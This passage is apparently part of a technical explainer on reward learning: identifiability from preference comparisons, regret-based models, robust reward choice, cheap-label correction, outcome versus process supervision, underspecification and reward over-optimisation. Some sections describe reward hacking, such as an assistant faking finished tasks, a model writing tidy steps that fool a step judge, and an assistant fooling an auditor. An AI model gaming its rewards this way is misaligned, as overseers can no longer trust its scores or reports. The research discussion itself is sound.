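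The constants $c(x)$ don't matter if the developer only wants to rank answers to one prompt. A program that generates ten answers and returns the one with the highest score picks the same answer whatever $c(x)$ is. The constants don't affect policy training either, because the policy determines the answer but not the prompt, so adding $c(x)$ changes every policy's expected score by the same amount. The penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't alter this, because it doesn't depend on the scores.

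The constants matter when the developer compares a score with a fixed number. Suppose the support company sends an answer to the customer if it scores at least 5 and otherwise passes the question to an employee. If the two answers score 2 and 1, neither goes out, but if they score 7 and 6, either could. The comparisons fit both pairs of scores equally well, so the company can't use them to determine whether the better answer is good enough to send. It may just be a little less wrong than the other.

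The same problem arises if a developer uses scores to find the prompts the assistant handles badly, or keeps only the highest-scoring examples from a mixed collection for further training. The part of the score that all answers to a prompt share comes from the reward model's starting weights and from how it generalises between prompts. No comparison has tested that part, though the scores may look sensible across prompts. To use a threshold, the company would need some absolute judgements, such as labels marking answers as acceptable or unacceptable.

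### When people compare parts of a task

For longer tasks, annotators often compare short segments, such as two clips of a robot moving. The usual model assumes that they add up the rewards within each segment and favour the higher total, or partial return:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{A} r - \sum_{B} r\Big).$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that this model can fail to identify the reward in three situations. Their definition of identifiability is lenient, requiring only that the learned reward have the same optimal policies as the true one. In the terms of the previous section, the data in these situations can be insufficient even for the particular use of finding optimal policies.

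Comparisons can leave the best action open when people choose without noise. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, while a risky action is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. If the win is worth 11, the risky action earns 0.5 on average and is the better choice. If the win is worth 9, it loses 0.5 on average and the safe action is better. But a person who compares outcomes without error ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so no number of such comparisons can settle whether to take the risk. Knox and colleagues also construct tasks without randomness in which comparisons of fixed-length segments leave the best action open.

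Another is when a task can take a varying number of steps. If both segments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both totals equally and doesn't change the choice probabilities. But it can change which policy is best. If an agent on a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, its best policy is to get there as fast as possible. If 2 points are added per step, the agent gains 1 point for every step it stays on the grid, so its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. In grid-world experiments, Knox and colleagues found that the partial-return model performed catastrophically in tasks of this kind unless they patched the method. They suspect that the common practice of making every episode equally long is partly a response to the same problem.

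This is consistent with the theorem that noisy comparisons of fragments detect all three changes, because the two results assume different data. Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between fragments of any length, including a single step against no step at all. In the grid example, that comparison would reveal whether a step is rewarded or penalized. Knox and colleagues require both fragments to be the same length, as is common in practice. How much comparisons reveal about a reward can therefore depend on the lengths of the fragments.

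In the remaining case, each segment contains only one step, so the discount factor has no effect on the comparison because there is no later reward to discount. Suppose an action earns 1 point now, and an alternative earns 2 points one step later. The alternative is better if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and worse if it is 0.4, but single-step comparisons are consistent with both values. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known language models trained with RLHF up to then used one-step segments. This is not a problem if the task ends after one answer. In a long conversation, though, the developer has to decide how much a later good result is worth, so the discount factor must come from another source.

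Knox and colleagues propose a different model of how people choose. Instead of adding up rewards, they suggest, people look at how far each segment departs from the best possible decisions. The measure of this is regret:

$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_{t} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the best expected return from state $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the best expected return from $s_t$ if the first action is $a_t$. Each action adds to the regret unless it is optimal. The person prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability $\sigma(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))$.

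In one illustration, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't yet hit it, while another avoids a crash with only a scrape. Only the second car loses points within its clip, so the partial-return model ranks the first higher. The regret model ranks the second higher, as most people probably would.

With unlimited data, the regret model is always identifiable in the lenient sense, with or without noise. Segments that contain only optimal actions have zero regret, so they rank highest. The top segments therefore show which actions are optimal in every state, and these determine the optimal policies. In the gambling example, people who choose by regret prefer the risky action when the win is worth 11, even if the clip shows it losing. When the win is worth 9, they prefer the safe action, even to a clip where the gamble pays off.

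The result depends on people choosing this way, and Knox and colleagues list three assumptions behind it. First, choices must follow the logistic formula or something close to it, though the proof needs only that people choose the lower-regret segment more than half the time. Second, people must be able to recognise optimal behaviour, which is less likely on tasks they find harder. Third, when luck is involved, they must judge the decision rather than the outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either one, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question.

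People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk were trained on a delivery game and then compared segments of play, to test whether the regret model or the partial return model fits real choices better. The agent moves across a grid, gains 50 points at its destination, loses 50 if it runs into a sheep, and loses more points on brick roads than on white ones. The regret model predicted the choices better, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. The game has simple rules that the subjects had learned, which favours the assumption that people can spot good play. Its outcomes don't depend on chance, so the experiment couldn't test whether people ignore luck.

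Choosing by regret also has a drawback when the environment changes. Regret depends only on advantages, which redistribution does not change. Judging the outcome of a router restart gives information about how much better a fix is than a cut-off, but judging only the decision to restart does not. The regret model is therefore better at identifying the best policy in the original environment, while outcome comparisons can contain information that the developer will need in a new one.

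### Choosing when the data run out

What should a developer do if no further data are available? Most methods pick an arbitrary member of the compatible set and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever has the smallest loss in the worst case. Let $L(r,x)$ be the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ turns out to be the true reward, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the compatible set. The developer should choose

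$$x^* \in \arg\min_{x}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r,x).$$

For each option $x$, we find the compatible reward function under which choosing $x$ has the most regret, then pick the option whose maximum regret is smallest. An option can be a policy, a prediction or another reward function, depending on what the developer needs.

An earlier version of the work, *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), gives the example of a driver who is late and does 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. This person may always drive fast, or may do so only when late. When there is no hurry, the first explanation predicts a speed of 100 and the second predicts 50. Choosing either could be wrong by 50, so the criterion chooses 75, which limits the error to 25. The developer can be certain that 75 is wrong, because neither explanation predicts it.

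The best reward function to train on can likewise lie outside the compatible set. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three actions and two compatible reward functions. One function gives the actions 1, 0 and 0.5 points, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. Training on either function leads to its highest-scoring action, which loses a full point if the other function is the true one. Training on a function that ranks the third action highest limits the loss to half a point, even though neither compatible function ranks that action highest.

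Sometimes the robust criterion removes the loss entirely. Suppose the developer knows that the expert's policy is optimal but doesn't know whether other policies are equally good. A reward function that gives 0 for everything is then compatible, because it makes every policy optimal, but a system trained on it could end up doing anything. Under the robust criterion, the developer chooses a reward function for which the expert's policy is the only optimal one. This loses nothing whichever compatible function is true, because the expert's policy is optimal under all of them.

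The criterion can also show that an ambiguity hardly matters. If one compatible reward function makes an action best and another puts it 0.01 points behind the best, the data fail the sufficiency test of Skalse and colleagues. But a developer who takes the action loses at most 0.01 points, which may be acceptable.

In a small simulation, Lazzati and Metelli gave an algorithm six pieces of feedback from an artificial person with preferences about objects on a road. The algorithm had to estimate how much this person preferred one driving policy to another. The true difference was 0.39, but the rewards compatible with the feedback gave values from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm chose the midpoint, 0.2, which had a worst-case error of 0.82, compared with 1.64 for an arbitrary compatible reward. The method can at most halve the worst-case error when the loss behaves like an ordinary distance. The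 remaining error was still large here, as the range included zero and so the feedback hadn't settled which policy the person preferred.

The worst case can include possibilities that the developer would immediately reject. In the example of the assistant that can fake a finished task, with an effort of 1 for real work, working earns 2 points under every compatible setting, and faking earns $b$, which could be anything from 0 to 3. An assistant that always works loses at most 1 point, when $b = 3$, while one that always fakes can lose 2. The criterion selects faking a third of the time, because that limits the loss to two thirds of a point. It protects equally against the possibility that the developer wants fakes and the possibility that they don't. A developer who knows that fakes are unwanted has to use that knowledge, which isn't in the scores, to remove the settings that favour faking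 before applying the criterion. A developer who can assign probabilities to the settings can instead minimise the average loss.

The guarantee also depends on the true reward being in the compatible set. In the misspecified example, where the scores came from the reviewer's beliefs, the compatible set shrank to the single setting (0, 3). The criterion would select faking, with a calculated worst-case loss of zero, when the actual loss is 2 points. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that stronger assumptions about the data reduce the loss one can calculate but introduce a misspecification error that one can't.

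The developer must also know in advance how the reward will be used, because a choice that is safe for one purpose may be poor for another, and must have a way to solve the minimisation. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, uses demonstrations and comparisons to estimate how much better one given policy is than another. It is guaranteed to need data and computing time that grow only moderately with the size of the task, but it works with explicit lists of states and actions. The 2026 ICLR version, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*, has the same scope and adds simulations of the algorithm's performance. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so a developer would need some other way to describe the compatible set before looking for the worst case in it.

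## Sparse feedback: few trusted labels and verdicts on the final result

Choosing cautiously among compatible settings limits the damage from missing data. Most developers would rather have the data, but they often can't afford it. The support company could pay an auditor to trace what happened to the refunds, but perhaps only for a hundred chats out of ten thousand.

### Correcting a cheap label with a few trusted ones

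Suppose the company wants to estimate the share of 10,000 chats in which the assistant solved the customer's problem. A language model judges all of them at low cost and marks 80 per cent as solved. An auditor checks a random sample of 100 and finds that 70 were solved, but the model had marked 82 of the same 100 as solved. The model therefore overestimated the share in the sample by 12 percentage points. The company subtracts 12 points from the model's 80 per cent and estimates that the assistant solved the problem in 68 per cent of all the chats.

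Angelopoulos and colleagues popularised this method in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference, although survey statisticians had used close relatives of it for decades. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, write the estimate as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}} Y_i + \lambda\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} s_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}} s_i\right],$$

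where $Y_i$ is the trusted label for chat $i$, $s_i$ is the cheap one, $n$ is 100 and $N$ is 10,000. With $\lambda = 1$ this gives $0.70 + (0.80 - 0.82) = 0.68$. With $\lambda = 0$ the company ignores the model and reports the auditor's 70 per cent.

Even a badly biased model leaves the estimate unbiased, because the model's bias enters both terms in the brackets and cancels on average, provided the audited chats are a random sample. If the auditor checked only chats that led to complaints, the model's error there could differ from its error elsewhere. The method also assumes the trusted labels are correct, so it can't correct for an auditor whom the assistant has fooled.

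The model has judged every chat, so its average of 80 per cent has no sampling error. All the uncertainty comes from the correction, which is estimated from 100 audited chats. Suppose the model marked 14 unsolved problems in those chats as solved and 2 solved ones as unsolved. The standard error of the correction is then about 3.8 points, compared with 4.6 points for an estimate from the auditor's labels alone. It would still be 3.8 points if the model judged a million chats instead of 10,000. To halve it, the company would need about 400 audited chats.

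Choosing the best $\lambda$ helps a little. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)S_Y^2\,(1-\rho^2),$$

where $S_Y^2$ is the variance of the trusted labels and $\rho$ is their correlation with the cheap ones. In the example $\rho$ is about 0.6, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.72, and the standard error falls to 3.7 points. All 10,000 machine judgements together are worth about 57 extra audits. For the cheap labels to halve the standard error that the auditor's labels have alone, the correlation would have to be about 0.87.

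The company gets a more accurate average, but it still doesn't know which of the other 9,900 chats the model misjudged. If it then trains the assistant to get better ratings from the model, the model's error may change, and the old audits would no longer measure it.

### Borrowing the error pattern from other tasks

Evaluators often have many related questions and only 20 to 40 trusted labels for each. If the cheap judge makes similar mistakes on all the questions, labels from the others should help. But using the same correction for every question would be a mistake. If the judge overstates success by 12 points on refunds and by 2 on deliveries, the average correction of 7 is wrong for both.

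For each task, Emmenegger and colleagues' method uses the trusted labels from all the other tasks to fit a curve that converts the judge's score into the label a person would probably give. It applies this curve to the judge's scores on the task in question, then estimates and subtracts the remaining error using only that task's own labels. The curve makes the estimate more precise only if the tasks share an error pattern. The correction doesn't depend on a shared pattern, so even with a useless curve the intervals are still valid in large samples, though wider.

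The curve must also be nonlinear to bring any further gain once $\lambda$ is tuned, as Emmenegger and colleagues prove. Stretching or shifting all the scores leaves their correlation with the trusted labels unchanged, and choosing the best $\lambda$ already achieves whatever stretching could. The relationship might be nonlinear if, for example, people rate two answers as practically identical whenever the judge's similarity score is above 0.6.

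They tried the method on answers that three language models gave to 186 questions about the 2024 US presidential election. They tested whether a model changes the substance of its answer when the user mentions a race or a party, as in "I am a Democrat." Each of the 72 tasks compared one model's answers under two such descriptions of the user. GPT-5 mini scored the similarity of every pair of answers, and people rated 40 pairs per task, with five ratings per pair, for a total of 14,400 ratings. The shared curve gave narrower confidence intervals than the usual method applied to each task separately. A second version, which also learns from the task's own labels in case the tasks differ, caught up with the shared curve as the number of labels grew.

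Nobody knows the true averages in the human data, so this study could measure how wide the intervals were but not how often they contained the truth. Emmenegger and colleagues measured the latter in a simulation, where GPT-5 mini supplied the "trusted" labels and the older GPT-4o mini the cheap ones. The shared curve again did best. But with few labels, every method's intervals missed the truth too often when the same labels were also used to set $\lambda$, and fixing $\lambda$ at 1 improved this. The human study therefore also fixed $\lambda$ at 1, so some of its gain may come from simple rescaling.

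### What a final verdict reveals about one step

Feedback is also sparse when a developer learns only how a long task ended, which is called outcome supervision. Under process supervision, a person or program judges each step as well.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 per cent of runs if it gets a certain early step wrong, and in 52 per cent if it gets the step right. It often recovers from the mistake, and it often fails for other reasons. To detect the difference from outcomes, a developer has to compare two groups of runs. With $n$ runs in each, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.52 \times 0.48)/n}$. For a test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference, the difference must equal $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors, so

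$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.4996}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}800 \text{ runs per group}.$$

With 100 runs per group, the standard error is 7 points, and the runs with the correct step would do worse about four times in ten. Someone who can reliably judge the step needs to look at it only once.

The number of runs needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference in success rate. A step that raises the success rate from 50 to 70 per cent can be detected with about 90 runs per group. Outcomes are therefore a reasonable way to find the few steps that decide a task, but a poor way to find those that matter only a little or for reasons other than success. For example, an agent that deletes a warning and reaches a correct result gets the same verdict as one that reaches it without deleting the warning.

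### How the signal fades over a long chain

The effect of a step on the outcome also tends to shrink as more steps follow it. Suppose work is either on track or off track, and has a 5 per cent chance of switching at each step. After one step, work that began on track has a 95 per cent chance of being on track, and work that began off track has a 5 per cent chance. Each further step shrinks the gap between these two probabilities by a tenth. After 20 steps they are 56 and 44 per cent. After 37 they are 51 and 49 per cent, and a developer again needs nearly 10,000 runs per group to tell which group began on track.

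Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, turns this into a general lower bound. It concerns a chain of $H$ steps and two hypotheses about step $t$, such as that the step was valid or that it contained an error. The quantity $\Delta^2$ measures how distinguishable the two hypotheses are immediately after the step, and $\eta$ is the largest fraction of this that can survive each later step. Any test based on outcomes alone then needs at least

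$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

runs, where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable sum of the two error probabilities. (The formula holds when $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ is at most 1. Above that, a few runs may be enough.) With $\eta = 0.9$, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a step 50 steps before the end needs at least 1,600 runs, and a step 100 steps before the end needs at least 305,000. Solving for the distance gives what Emadi calls the critical horizon. In one of the paper's examples, a million runs reach back about 110 steps if $\eta$ is 0.9 and only 32 if it is 0.7.

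The proof assumes independent runs of a fixed policy, two hypotheses that differ only at step $t$, and a state after each step that contains everything relevant to the next. It also assumes that every later step blurs the difference, so that $\eta$ is below 1. The strength of the result depends mostly on this last assumption. Suppose errors are permanent and each later step has a 1 per cent chance of introducing one. Work that is correct after step $t$ then has a 61 per cent chance of still being correct 50 steps later, while work that already contains an error has no chance. A developer could tell these apart from a handful of runs. The bound is severe for tasks in which agents often go off course and often recover. Emadi's tests of the decay matched the formula almost exactly, but this was expected because they used artificial chains built to satisfy the assumptions. The tests on real language-model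 reasoning concerned other predictions, so they don't establish how fast the signal fades there.

In 2025, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved a more optimistic result, that outcome and process supervision need amounts of data that differ only by a polynomial factor, provided the policy that collects the data visits the relevant situations often enough. Emadi argues that long chains in which any step may fail violate this condition, because the required coverage grows exponentially with length.

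Running the agent many times from the same point helps less if the runs tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.2 between runs, 500 runs are equivalent to about 5 independent ones. In Emadi's experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation was about 0.49, and extra runs stopped helping at the equivalent of 2.2 independent runs. Checking an intermediate result helps more because the signal then passes through fewer steps. In the 100-step example, one check in the middle reduces the minimum number of runs for the hardest step from 305,000 to about 1,600.

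### Judging the steps directly

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) showed that in mathematics, a reward model trained on human judgements of individual steps can outperform one trained only on final answers. Human step labels are expensive, so later researchers have looked for cheaper ways to label steps.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a small model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, whose reference solutions contain intermediate calculations. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched the reference, with a penalty for very long answers. The outcome reward depended only on the final answer. They kept the other training settings fixed and varied the weight on the step reward:

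| Weight on step reward | Correct final answers (1,319 questions) | Valid reasoning (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.75% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 49.30% | – |
| 0.5 | 57.40% | – |
| 0.9 | 61.10% | 60% |
| 1 (steps only) | 63.73% | 22% |

Step rewards alone gave ten points more accuracy than outcome rewards alone. Palandye and colleagues also describe the resulting reasoning as more valid, but they found about 10 of 45 solutions valid with step rewards and 18 with outcome rewards. The sample is small, so chance may explain some of the gap. Another plausible explanation is that the step reward checked each calculation but not whether the calculations fitted together. The model trained on steps alone wrote much longer solutions, often with contradictions between steps. Matching a reference solution is only a proxy for reasoning well.

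Most tasks have no reference steps, so developers use a process reward model, a network trained to score steps. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) combines one with a program that checks final answers. The smaller model in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters, failed every attempt on 46 per cent of the training problems, so it could learn nothing from them by training on outcomes alone. The method uses step scores only on those problems, and uses the checker alone when some attempts succeed and others fail.

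The reported improvements average about 20 per cent for the smaller model and 12 per cent for one with 7 billion parameters. These are averages of relative gains on six tests, and low starting scores inflate them. On a competition test with 30 questions, the larger model went from 6.67 to 10 per cent, which is the equivalent of one more correct answer but counts as a gain of 50 per cent. Average accuracy rose from 24.8 to 27.8 per cent for the smaller model and from 42.0 to 43.6 per cent for the larger. An improved form of outcome-only training, with no step scores, brought the smaller model to 26.6 per cent, so the step scores seem to have helped only a little.

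Replacing the checker with the step scores was far worse for the smaller model, whose average accuracy dropped to 10 per cent. When Agrawal and colleagues tracked this kind of training on difficult problems, the step judge's scores rose quickly but the share of correct answers barely changed. The model had learned to write tidy numbered steps that earned high scores but led to wrong answers. A second step judge, not used in training, gave these solutions an average of 0.03, compared with 0.51 from the first. Solutions from the combined method scored 0.14 with the second judge and 0.20 with the first. Agrawal and colleagues take this as a sign of better reasoning, but both methods got fewer than 2 per cent of the final answers right in this comparison, and the second judge is also a proxy.

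Part of the trouble is how these judges get their labels. A common method has a model finish a solution several times from a given step, and counts the step as good if some of the attempts reach the right answer. But a model can reach the right answer from a wrong step, as Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. These labels also have the sample-size problem. A few attempts can expose a dead end, but they can't distinguish a 52 per cent chance of success from a 50 per cent chance.

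### When outcome training teaches step-checking

Fan and colleagues argue that developers may not need step labels. They trained language models to judge mathematical solutions. Each model reasons in writing, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward depends only on the verdict. If checking the steps carefully leads to better verdicts, training should reinforce careful checking even though nobody grades it.

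Trained on 3,200 labelled solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. A published step judge trained on human labels scored 56.5, though it used a different base model. This result is consistent with Emadi's bound, which covers what one can learn from outcome labels alone. A language model that already knows some algebra can recognise a wrong step, so training on the verdicts only has to teach it to use that knowledge.

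Written reasoning was essential to the improvement. In a comparison with a related model that had scored 63.8 on finding errors before training, the version that wrote out its reasoning first gained 13.9 points during the first pass through the data, while a version that output only the labels gained 0.7.

Fan and colleagues support their argument with an inequality:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

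The left side is the information about the validity of the steps, $Y$, that the written reasoning $Z$ adds to the model's initial representation $R$ of the solution. On the right side, $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome $D$ before reasoning, $H_b(P_e)$ is a penalty for wrong verdicts, and $H(D \mid Y, R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if we knew whether each step was valid. Suppose the outcome is initially a coin toss (1 bit of uncertainty) and the model's verdicts are wrong 10 per cent of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits. If the validity of the steps fully determines the outcome, the reasoning must add at least 0.53 bits of information about it. If the outcome would still be uncertain at odds of 80 to 20, that subtracts another 0.72 bits. The right side is then negative, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that the reasoning adds any information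 about the steps.

Even in the favourable case, the inequality doesn't guarantee that the model finds the step that went wrong. Reasoning that contained only the correct verdict would satisfy it, because knowing that a solution failed is already information about its steps. The reward doesn't require the model to find the faulty step either, since a correct verdict gets the same reward whichever step the model identifies as wrong.

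Agent tasks are a natural test of the condition because an agent can fail without taking a clearly wrong step, for example by never looking up information it needed. On AgentProcessBench, which covers tasks such as web research and customer service, the same 4-billion-parameter model improved from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent at finding the first error, a gain of about 5 points, compared with 25 in mathematics. Two other models gained 2.5 and 4.5 points on average, but one of them got worse on one of the four sets of tasks.

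The method can fail even when the condition holds. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another of the models that Fan and colleagues trained on mathematics, quickly got better at predicting whether a solution was correct, but its ability to find the wrong step peaked early and then declined. They suspect that it had found a shortcut to the verdict. A version first trained on a stronger model's reasoning improved at both. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when verdicts stop improving and the written reasoning gets shorter. This requires no step labels, but a developer would still need some to check whether training stopped in time.

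## Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes real counterparts to the support company's two fictional assistants, which had equal ratings but different habits. The group of forty researchers, mostly at Google, found such cases in every application they examined, from photographs to hospital records. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which the developer takes from the same source as the training data and sets aside for testing.

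The models a procedure could return with nearly equal scores form a compatible set, though a looser one than in the earlier examples because the scores need not match exactly. Researchers had studied such sets before D'Amour and colleagues showed that ordinary training can produce models from the set that behave differently in use, even when only the random seed changes between runs.

### Fifty copies of one image classifier

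In one experiment, they trained ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising objects in photographs, fifty times on ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. They changed only the random seed, the number from which the computer generates the starting weights and the other random choices in training.

They then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour the ordinary test doesn't cover. Most of these used the ordinary test photographs with a strong distortion added. Another used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

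| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The models' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the fifty models would be about 11 points apart. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a model's scores on ordinary and distorted photographs, so a developer couldn't have used the ordinary test to choose a model that did well on the distorted ones.

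The researchers repeated the experiment with thirty copies of a larger network that had first learned from 300 million other images. This network was much more accurate on every test. The spread on pixelated photographs fell to 0.8 points, but the spread on photographs with changed contrast rose to 1.9, so a larger model and more data did not remove the problem.

### Telling it apart from a mismatch in the data

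A model can also fail because its training data differ systematically from the cases it is used on. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnosed skin cancer partly from ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they found suspicious. The ink reflected the doctors' examinations, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse on held-out photographs. Any model trained well on these data will rely on the ink, and will do worse on patients whose lesions no doctor has marked.

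A mismatch like this should make all the models from one procedure fail in much the same way, whereas underspecification makes some fail while others with the same test score don't. Both can happen at once. The average image classifier lost 56 points on pixelated photographs, but most of that loss was common to all fifty copies, and underspecification accounts only for the differences between them.

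The remedies differ too. A developer who wants a model to ignore the ink has to accept a lower score on the original test or collect different data. If the procedure is underspecified, one of the models with equal test scores may already behave well, and choosing it needn't lower the score.

Underspecification can occur even when the developer's assumptions are exactly right. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day at first and stays infectious for $D$ days. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of $\beta - 1/D$, and this rate is almost all that the case counts reveal. Suppose it is 0.2. Then $\beta$ could be 0.3 with $D = 10$, or 1.2 with $D = 1$. With $R = \beta D$, the largest share of the population infected at any one time is

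$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln R}{R},$$

which is 30 per cent for the first pair and 1.5 per cent for the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated artificial case counts from this model and fitted them by small automatic steps. The pair they ended with, and so the forecast, depended on the value of $D$ at which they started.

Seeds also affect language models. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times, then trained each copy twenty times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent accurate. In a stress test with sentences about occupations, they differed in how strongly they linked pronouns to gender stereotypes. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, so some of the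 difference came from pretraining.

### Reward models with nearly equal accuracy

Reward models usually start as pretrained language models, so they could inherit such differences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining a language model five times from scratch, changing only the seed. They then trained each copy to score answers in five separate runs, again changing only the seed, which produced 25 reward models. They did this at three model sizes and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering users helpfully and writing factually accurate summaries.

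The models scored similarly on held-out data. The largest models agreed with human preferences on 69.2 per cent of the pairs of helpful answers (standard deviation 0.6 points) and 71.4 per cent of the pairs of Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points).

Eisenstein and colleagues then had the reward models choose the best of several new answers to the same prompt. With sixteen answers to choose from, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best one more than half the time. Some disagreements may have been harmless, since the best two answers can be almost equally good. More worryingly, the answers that one reward model ranked highest got clearly lower scores from models with a different pretraining seed. Models with the same pretraining seed gave them higher scores, and this difference persisted at the largest model size.

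The disagreement grew during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries of each post from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The average correlation between the rankings fell furthest when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak, and it was lower for pairs from different pretraining runs.

### Why optimisation makes it worse

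In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Goodhart's law, as people now usually state it, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

We can see one reason by calculating what happens when a program picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers. Suppose answer quality is normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The highest score is then about 2.5 on average. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of that score is quality and half is error.

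A second reward model, equally accurate but with independent errors, would give that answer only 1.25 points on average. If the program chooses from 1,000 answers, the top score rises to about 4.6 points, of which about 2.3 are error. The gap between the two models' scores for the chosen answer almost doubles, although both models are as accurate as before on ordinary answers.

True quality still rises in this example, but more slowly than the score. True quality can fall if the reward model makes large errors on rare answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand is of a bad kind with a quality of −2, but the reward model gives it a score of 8, higher than any ordinary answer is likely to get.

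| Number of answers to choose from | Chance that at least one is of the bad kind | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.4 |

A test on held-out comparisons would probably not reveal this flaw. Only about one pair in 500 would include the kind of bad answer that the model overrates, so the flaw could lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The 25 reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues differed in accuracy by more than that. Another reward model with the same accuracy might overrate a different kind of answer, or none.

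Reinforcement learning also moves the policy towards answers that the chosen reward model overrates, but more gradually. If equally accurate reward models overrate different answers, they disagree most about those answers.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, define over-optimisation as training that continues to raise the learned reward while the true reward starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic study of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every version of a policy would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large one, then used the large model to score policies trained on the smaller ones. According to Coste and colleagues, larger reward models and more data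 reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

If equally accurate reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several of them and be suspicious of answers on which they disagree. Such a group is called an ensemble. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of its members. One is to take the average, $\bar r$. The others are pessimistic:

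$$\min_i r_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

The minimum is a relative of choosing by worst-case loss. The other rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement, whose weight $\lambda$ the developer chooses.

Suppose four reward models give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 8, while all five give another answer 3 points. The averages are 3.2 and 3, so a policy trained on them would favour the first answer. The second answer scores higher if we use the minimum (3 points to 2) or the average minus $\lambda$ times the variance (3 points to 0.32 with $\lambda = 0.5$). But if all five reward models give the first answer 8 points, it scores higher under all three rules.

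The reward models in an ensemble also need a common scale. Comparisons leave one constant per prompt undetermined, so the lowest score may simply come from the model with the lowest constant. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

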